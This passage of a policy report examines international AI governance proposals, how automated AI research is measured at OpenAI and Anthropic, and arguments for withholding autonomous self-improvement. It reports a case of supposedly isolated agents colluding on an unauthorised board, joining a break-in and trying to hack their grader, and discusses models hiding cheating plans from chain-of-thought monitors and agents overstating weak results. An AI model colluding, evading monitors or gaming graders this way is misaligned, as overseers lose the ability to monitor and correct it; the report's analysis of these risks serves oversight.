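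Such a channel might reveal little about self-improvement, because their definition of an incident excludes problems that develop slowly. The definition covers only discrete events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. A company that gradually handed its research over to AI would have nothing to report until something went badly wrong.

玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state media, calls for a stricter arrangement. Its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* argues that the two countries must first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how soon, what to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. Karson and Koh want no enforceable commitments, arguing that a channel with few requirements is easier to set up. That is probably right for a first version, but governments are most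 likely to keep quiet about the incidents that embarrass them most, and a voluntary channel would allow them to do so.

### An exchange of information or a bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander think experts from each government should use the dialogue to share their methods for testing models and reducing risks, not to negotiate, and that each country should then act for its own reasons. They cite the 2024 nuclear statement as a model. Neither country's decision to keep people in charge of its weapons depended on the other doing the same.

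This should work for precautions that a country would take whatever its rival does, such as preventing software from launching its missiles by mistake. It is less likely to work for withholding self-improvement if each government believes that the other would gain a decisive advantage by going ahead. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander criticise, wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Such a bargain suits the problem better but is much harder to reach. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

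Neither approach appears to have put automated research on the agenda. Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Testing before release leaves out any model that a company never releases, though negotiators could interpret the phrase about human judgment to cover research inside a laboratory.

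### China's objection and its own organisation

Many Chinese experts welcomed the talks, but some objected in advance to anything like an American-led standard. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects their views from May 2026. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept being drawn into risk assessment or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She wanted cooperation to be reciprocal, stick to high-risk issues and include developing countries, so that AI governance did not become a closed club.

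Her objection is mainly about who writes the rules. She would accept exchanges on subjects including incident reporting and methods of evaluating models, and she counts loss of control over autonomous systems among the high-risk issues. OpenAI proposes standards on much the same subjects, but it would have them written by a group of institutes that doesn't include China and is led by CAISI, which has orders to secure American dominance. Chinese officials could find the technical content sensible and still refuse to adopt it.

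Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping US-China framework unrealistic and preferred narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on evaluation and joint exercises. An essay from CICIR, a leading Chinese foreign policy institute, argued that only China and the United States can bring the rest of the world to an effective framework. That view is hard to reconcile with Cai's wish to avoid a club of a few technological powers.

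China is also promoting its own institution, a world AI cooperation organisation that it first proposed in 2025. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". At a later summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, he proposed a shared community for open-source AI and a cloud platform.

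These offers could weaken the incentive Altman suggested in July, which was to share American technology with countries that follow the rules. Almost all Chinese models are open, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Suppose a ministry in a poor country would pay $5 million a year for an American model and could run a slightly worse Chinese one for $1 million. The threat of losing the American model would give that country little reason to accept rules it disliked. China could also use its offers to win support for its own standards, though it would have trouble enforcing them on people who had already downloaded the models.

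MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the bilateral talks separate from both China's organisation and a US-led coalition suggested at a G7 meeting. That may protect the talks from a contest over leadership, but it also makes two sets of international standards more likely, which is roughly the fragmentation OpenAI says it wants to prevent.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued an appeal that goes further in several respects. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It asks companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments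 to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

OpenAI ruled out mandatory prerelease review in its international standards, while these leaders ask for mandatory testing. Their appeal also provides for a response when a threshold is reached, even if only a meeting. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal binds nobody, creates no agency and doesn't say what the thresholds would be. It also doesn't ask for a slowdown, so a country could sign it and carry on racing.

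Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, five of the ten countries that OpenAI wants to work with. So some governments are ready to follow a lead, and some of them want stricter rules than OpenAI is offering. But France, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India had not joined, and neither had the United States and China, which host the leading developers.

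Stubb would personally prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. But he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN would run it. Støre would like the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, to take it up because those groups are smaller and more focused. Another advantage is that the United States belongs to both, although only the G20 includes China.

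Two days after the launch, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported. The council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. None of the five had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch, and a president who says he won't allow anything to control or stifle the technology could block a binding rule.

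Some of the work is going ahead without such a rule. In Paris on November 9, Finland, other governments, researchers and several of the largest AI companies promised to check whether the strongest models have dangerous abilities and to warn one another of serious incidents, as Teige (2026) reported in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. These pledges overlap heavily with OpenAI's proposed standards on measurement and incidents.

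Critics think appeals of this kind give companies time to carry on. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. This would be quicker than a treaty, and it might well make companies more careful about where their agents can go. But hacking laws usually require intent, which is hard to prove when nobody told the agent to break in. They also apply only once an agent has entered a system without authorization, so they wouldn't stop a company from handing all its research over to AI on its own computers.

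## How much AI research is automated, and how it is measured

To stop a company from handing all its research over to AI, a government would first need to know how much the company had already handed over. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on this in September 2026, and Anthropic also has a test for whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. The figures measure different things, and the companies produced most of them themselves. The evidence so far suggests that people still direct the research at both companies, but AI is making it considerably faster, at least at Anthropic.

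### OpenAI's count of agent work

By its own measurements, OpenAI has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which is on the second rung of the automation ladder. Much of the evidence in its September report is about how heavily its staff use coding agents. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, its agents ran for less total time than its people worked.

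The 3.1 figure is roughly what a company would get if each researcher left one agent running around the clock, since that agent would put in three eight-hour workdays a day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A company could raise the number by starting agents it didn't need, or lower it by buying faster hardware that finished the same work in fewer hours.

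OpenAI also measured whether the agents succeeded, grouping tasks by how long a person would have needed and using an AI classifier to judge the results. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. A research intern is supposed to handle longer tasks too, and OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

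The success rate leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier marked as uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the rate is 67 per cent, but it would be 40 per cent if the uncertain tasks counted as failures. The intervention figure is even easier to change. If a manager told researchers to let agents finish before correcting them, the number of interventions would fall without any improvement in the AI.

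The most relevant figure for self-improvement is probably the share of AI agents' output that goes to high-level planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, using a taxonomy from the research organisation Epoch AI. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share, which supports OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities. But the share of text is a poor way to weigh decisions. A decision to abandon a project may take fifty words while the code for its replacement takes fifty thousand, so the figure would hardly change even if AI took over every such decision.

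OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown significantly. More experiments do not necessarily lead to more discoveries. One commenter on a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

### Anthropic's 26 per cent

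Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to what a restriction on self-improvement would need, because it rates what people still do. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

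Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI at AL5 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person. An AI could do that for a small software fault long before it could do it for a new model, so the first AL5 task at Anthropic would not by itself be fully autonomous RSI.

Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, and says it used its own models to make the ratings. Using models makes the exercise easy to repeat every month, but nobody outside the company can repeat it without the records. Anthropic also decides which areas to measure and how to divide the work into tasks. For example, if Claude leads one large project and a person leads another, Claude's share is 50 per cent. That share falls to 10 per cent if the company lists the person's project as nine separate tasks and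 counts each task equally.

The word "supervises" is another weakness, because a hasty approval might leave the same record as a careful one. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect. Of more than a billion decisions, it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passed about 50 of them on to people. Researchers also supervise their own agents, so the work gets more human attention than these figures include, but an AL4 rating does not measure how much of the work the supervisor read or understood.

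### Why share is not speed

The share of a company's work that AI leads does not by itself determine how much faster the company moves. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, every day's work has equal weight, and each day's work must finish before the next can start. If AI leads 26 per cent of the work and does it instantly, people still need 74 days for the rest. By Amdahl's law, the project then runs at most 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast.

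This calculation assumes that the share reflects how long people would have taken, that the tasks come one after another, and that AI doesn't speed up the remaining 74 per cent. Different assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Calculation | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI does its 26 per cent instantly | 1 / 0.74 | 1.35 times |
| AI still needs a tenth of the time people took | 1 / (0.74 + 0.026) | 1.31 times |
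| The 26 per cent of tasks had taken only 5 per cent of people's time | 1 / 0.95 | 1.05 times |
| The 26 per cent ran alongside slower work that everyone had to wait for anyway | 1 / 1 | No change |
| AI does its 26 per cent instantly and doubles the speed of another 64 per cent | 1 / (0.10 + 0.32) | 2.38 times |

The last row is the most relevant to Anthropic, because roughly 64 per cent of its work was at AL3, where AI does large chunks of a task without leading it. Most of the gain in speed could therefore come from work the headline figure leaves out.

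AI's share of research work can also rise because AI does things that nobody would otherwise have done. If people still do 100 hours of work and AI adds 35 hours' worth of experiments, AI's share is 35/135, or 26 per cent. If those experiments produce nothing useful, research is no faster.

In June 2026, Anthropic said that human code review had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

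### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, includes a threshold based on how fast AI capabilities are improving. Cotra (2026) describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase must be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

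The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose an index of capabilities now rises by 15 points a year. If the fastest earlier rate was 8 points a year, progress is 1.9 times as fast, but if it was 10 points, progress is 1.5 times as fast. A company could get either result by choosing which earlier months to call "sustained". It could also attribute most of the improvement to a new training method rather than to AI assistance.

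Anthropic's position changed quickly during the autumn. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research substantially but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

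In early November, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it filed an amendment saying that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model probably had not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the company's expected progress.

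Letting a company act on a forecast is sensible, because safeguards that arrive after the doubling may be too late. But an outside evaluator can check a past test score much more easily than a forecast. A company also has a reason to report slow progress if crossing a threshold brings expensive safeguards, while one about to sell shares may want investors to think it is moving fast. Anthropic declared that it had crossed its own threshold, and METR had published a similar finding five days earlier.

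### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the speed of AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

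METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR used its own judgement to allow for other uncertainties and said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

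The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. METR had scores for three that Anthropic trained between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7, and that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

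METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, AI would then be responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, making research about 1.7 times as fast, well above the limit of 1.35 in the worked example. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, but if METR is roughly right, AI must have sped up much of the work that it didn't lead.

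Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports two reasons why METR might have overestimated the change. The index covers easily verified tasks, on which AI may improve faster than on others, and progress during the baseline period may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both figures could be accurate if people do some tasks 12 times as fast but then have to wait for computers or colleagues. But people are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid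 AI. They thought AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but it had increased it by 19 per cent, as Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* recounts. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason not to base a standard on surveys. METR had already criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and broad questions.

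Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, which is a serious limitation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a fair concern, but it is a problem for OpenAI's plan, which depends on countries sharing measurements they can trust.

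The access was still useful. METR concluded that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which nobody could have established from the public version.

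### Agents on open-ended research problems

Benchmark scores measure how well AI does on tasks where success has already been defined. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions with no such definition. The agent was given the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It had web access, but the papers were unpublished, so it could not look up the answers. It also had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

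The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

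To check whether the agent software had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. Nearly all the same failures appeared. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Anthropic has also released stronger models since then. The study is good evidence about mid-2026 models but weaker evidence about whatever the companies were using internally by November.

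Kirgis and colleagues also explain why counting AI-written papers that pass ordinary peer review would be a bad measure. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer could exploit this inconsistency by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the acceptances. If each paper had a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, twenty submissions would produce two acceptances on average.

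### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

Even a reliable finding that research has doubled in speed would not show whether the feedback loop can sustain itself, because that also depends on how much more work each improvement takes than the last. Suppose that each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and that one generation took 12 months. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two generations take 9 months and just under 7 months. If each improvement takes 2.5 times as much work, they take 15 months and almost 19 months. Measuring only the speed of research would show the same doubling in both cases.

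Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, a conclusion that depends entirely on that condition. According to The Indian Express, METR did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of various bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't judge whether METR found good evidence that research would keep accelerating or just little evidence that it would stop. Measurements over several generations of models, including how much work each generation took, would help far more than a single estimate.

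### Whether AI already builds its successors alone

OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous RSI is not happening today looks correct as of November 2026, at least for the two companies with published figures. Anthropic reported no area of its research at AL5. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use its models mainly as assistants, and according to McCandlish, the evaluators concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found were in judgement, which an AI would need to choose its own research. On November 30, Amodei wrote that today's AI can't yet build its successor without people but may soon be able to, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The same report quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", which fits the looser meaning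 of the term.

However, METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so a government that wanted to confirm the claim for other developers would have to rely mostly on those developers' own statements. The investigation also found signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

### What a shared measure would have to specify

A standard would need separate measures of share and speed, because neither can replace the other. For share, it would need one unit of work, and the hours a person would have needed are probably better than lines of code or words, though somebody has to estimate them. It should also separate work that people used to do from extra work that is done only because AI made it easy. For speed, it would have to fix the baseline period, the benchmarks and the set of developers in advance, since METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included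 every developer's models.

A measure would have to cover unreleased models and all of a company's research computing. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training it analysed fell by a further 59.2 per cent in a week. Allocation to its other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline. A measure that covered only the restricted model would have shown a sharp slowdown while total activity stayed almost the same.

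Companies could keep doing the first round of ratings, as long as someone else checked a sample. An AI safety institute could draw 200 work records at random and have its own experts rate them without seeing the company's answers. If the company rated 26 per cent of them AL4 and the experts rated 40 per cent AL4, the institute would know that the published share was too low. The institute would need access to internal records, and institutes would have to agree on how to protect them and what a company may redact. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its own employees', so at least one company accepts the principle of outside access.

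Human involvement needs its own test. An evaluator could add deliberately flawed plans to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught two out of twenty, people would still formally be in the loop but would have little control.

Finally, the measurements would have to be frequent. Claude went from leading less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research to leading 26 per cent in six months, so an annual assessment could miss most of the change.

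## Arguments for and against withholding autonomous self-improvement

Even with good figures on automated research, a government would still have to decide whether companies ought to stop before AI builds its successors alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they should, at least for now, and so do many scientists outside the companies. Their case comes to roughly four premises, the last of which people tend to leave unstated:

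1. If AI runs research by itself, people will lose the ability to follow what it is doing.
2. A flaw in one generation of AI can pass to the next, and people who can't follow the research are unlikely to catch it.
3. Automated research will raise capabilities faster than it improves the methods for controlling them.
4. A loss of control could be irreversible, while waiting costs comparatively little.

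The conclusion is that developers should keep people in the process until they can show that leaving them out is safe.

### Why people might lose track

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls AI "grown more than designed". He describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them and become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

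OpenAI has mainly checked how its models behave by reading their chain of thought, which works best if the company leaves that text alone in training. If it punished a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing the plan down. But agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and the company has to supervise many of those messages, so training increasingly affects reasoning that was supposed to stay untouched. Pachocki hopes that monitors with access to a model's internal activity can detect some of what the chain of thought no longer shows.

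This is happening while people still direct the research. The first premise is therefore well supported, but it is as much a reason to worry about automated research in general as about the final step to full autonomy. That step would make things worse because the research could continue even if nobody understood it.

### Twenty generations of inherited goals

Developers often train a model to behave well by having another AI grade its actions against written principles. If the grader tends to overlook agents' use of passwords they happen to find, it will reward the new model for finishing tasks that way, and the new model may later grade its own successor.

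Small risks add up over successive generations. Suppose each generation independently keeps the goals its developers intended with probability 0.99. The probability that twenty generations all do so is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. A developer that was 99 per cent sure of each step would therefore still face a nearly one-in-five chance of at least one failure.

If each of twenty generations, taken by itself, has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the probability that all are sound doesn't depend much on whether their failures are independent. Independence looks like the weak assumption, since generations that share a training method will tend to fail for the same reasons. But without it, the probability still only ranges from 0.80, if no two generations ever fail together and their chances of failing add up to 20 per cent, to 0.99, if one shared method either works for all twenty or fails for all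 twenty.

It matters far more whether the chance of failure stays at 1 per cent. A slightly flawed model may train and check its successor badly, and people may find each generation harder to examine than the last. If the chance of failure starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point with each generation, the probability that all twenty generations are sound falls to about 0.10. If people instead catch and correct nine in ten flawed models before those models build anything, a steady 1 per cent becomes 0.1 per cent and the probability rises to 0.98. This is a good argument for keeping people involved, provided their checks don't depend on the model they are checking.

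The 0.99 figure is invented, and no one knows the real one. Flaws also don't have to accumulate, because a later generation can improve on an earlier one. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that is the developer's own judgement, and people were directing the work.

### Which research speeds up more

Automation could speed up safety research too, so the third premise depends on how much it speeds up safety work relative to capabilities. Suppose that without automation, developers would reach a dangerous level of capability in 30 months and finish the safety work needed for that level in 24, six months early. If automation makes capabilities grow three times as fast but safety work only twice as fast, developers reach the dangerous level in 10 months and finish the safety work in 12, two months late. If safety work instead went four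 times as fast, it would be ready in six months, and holding back automation would be a mistake.

Pachocki gives a reason to expect the bad case, which is that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. A program's speed, for example, is easier to score automatically than an agent's behaviour in situations nobody has thought of. The failures of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in AI researchers also support this expectation, since much safety research consists of noticing when a reassuring result is misleading.

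### What a delay costs

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delaying AI would mean that some people die of diseases it could have cured. But if losing control of AI would be 100 times as bad as a year's delay, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing control by more than one percentage point. Withholding only full autonomy should also do less harm than delaying all AI progress, because supervised systems could continue medical research.

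Whether a delay lowers the risk depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models show what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

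### The Hugging Face incident as evidence

Amodei cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for slowing down. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Amodei writes that the agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

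The incident supports the first premise best. People were in charge at OpenAI, yet the company did not work out until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out. The incident also shows that training can carry over unevenly to new situations. According to Pachocki, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits associated with values they had learned elsewhere.

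However, no AI was designing a successor, and Mint quotes OpenAI as saying the incident was "not a direct result of RSI". It also happened during a hacking test, about the most likely setting for a break-in. So the incident isn't evidence that flaws pass between generations or that capabilities would run away. Someone could accept every detail and conclude that OpenAI needed better isolation for its tests, not a rule about self-improvement. The best reply is that in a fully autonomous laboratory, the AI would have to build and check that isolation.

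### Who has asked for limits, and in what words

The first and strictest wording came from the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing in March 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among the scientists who met there. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and it counts creating a new system of similar or greater ability as self-improvement.

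Two parts of that sentence go further than OpenAI's proposal. The scientists required "assistance" as well as approval, so a person could not merely approve the AI's work. They also wrote that no system should "be able" to do this, so a developer would violate the standard just by having such a system. OpenAI says only that developers should not pursue fully autonomous RSI. The scientists also put the burden of proof on developers and wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on its rules passing an international audit.

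"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of AI companies published on July 28, 2026, called on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. The letter did not call for a slowdown yet. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, signed it while saying he didn't know "whether or when" one might be needed.

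Amodei and Pachocki both signed the open letter. According to figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories included almost 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, a little over 3 per cent of OpenAI's and about 2 per cent of Google's AI staff, while xAI was notably absent. Some signatories are prominent, but the letter asked for so little that a signature is better evidence of worry about the pace of research than of support for a particular limit.

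In his September essay, Amodei called for slowing down now. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was already starting across the industry and that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with access like an employee's, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He mentioned limits on the rate of progress only in the second step and gave no number.

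Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that it had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let in outside evaluators. A few days later he wrote that "pacing" did not mean "stopping", but that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, according to The Free Press Journal. He gave equal weight to the danger that one person or company might use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. In the remarks quoted there, he set no limit on self-improvement.

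Elon Musk also backed Amodei's call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them could reduce misuse but would not limit self-improvement, because a model can help design its successor without being released.

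By November 30, Amodei was asking Congress for a law based on five principles, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Within four months, leading figures in the industry had gone from wanting the option to slow down to wanting a law that required it.

### Whether there is a line to draw

John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, says a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, and he thinks much of the fear rests on the idea of a runaway superintelligence. Mint quotes him as saying that efforts to have models train and improve new ones have brought "minor improvements, but not big creative leaps". If self-improvement is a matter of degree, a rule against it seems to forbid either the ordinary work that everyone does or nothing.

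Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, thinks the companies are now much closer to the bigger leaps. He calls full automation "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Even if the change is gradual, the law often sets limits where there is no natural cutoff. People become drunk gradually, for example, but England forbids driving with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood.

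The comparison also shows that autonomy in research, unlike the alcohol police test for, has no agreed measure. Thickstun's objection is therefore still a valid complaint about OpenAI's wording, but it isn't a reason to let AI work alone. His doubts about creative leaps slightly support withholding autonomy, because if AI working alone would produce only minor improvements, developers would give up little by keeping people involved.

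### Safety research that needs AI

Pachocki gives arguments both for and against waiting. Against it, he writes that developers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, meaning how they apply what they learned in training to new situations. He thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. On this view, developers may need to automate research in order to make automation safe. He also says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents in real time.

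The reply is that this help doesn't require full autonomy. A restriction on full autonomy would still allow OpenAI's plan for supervised automated researchers, which Lehane wants to work on alignment as well as capabilities. Anthropic's Claude agents have already worked on an open safety problem that people chose for them. People can also check a supervised agent's results before relying on them. If they suspect that a model's goals are flawed, they have little reason to trust safety research it did alone.

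The objection is therefore good against banning automated research but weak against withholding full autonomy. It would be stronger if human review slowed safety research so much that defences arrived too late. But review would also slow capabilities research in the same laboratory, and the worked example above suggests that what matters is how much it slows one relative to the other.

However, an exemption for safety work would be hard to enforce. Pachocki says that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined" with general progress. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made models better behaved and was also key to turning them into useful assistants. A company that wanted to get around a restriction could truthfully describe much of its capabilities research as safety research.

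### Rivals who carry on

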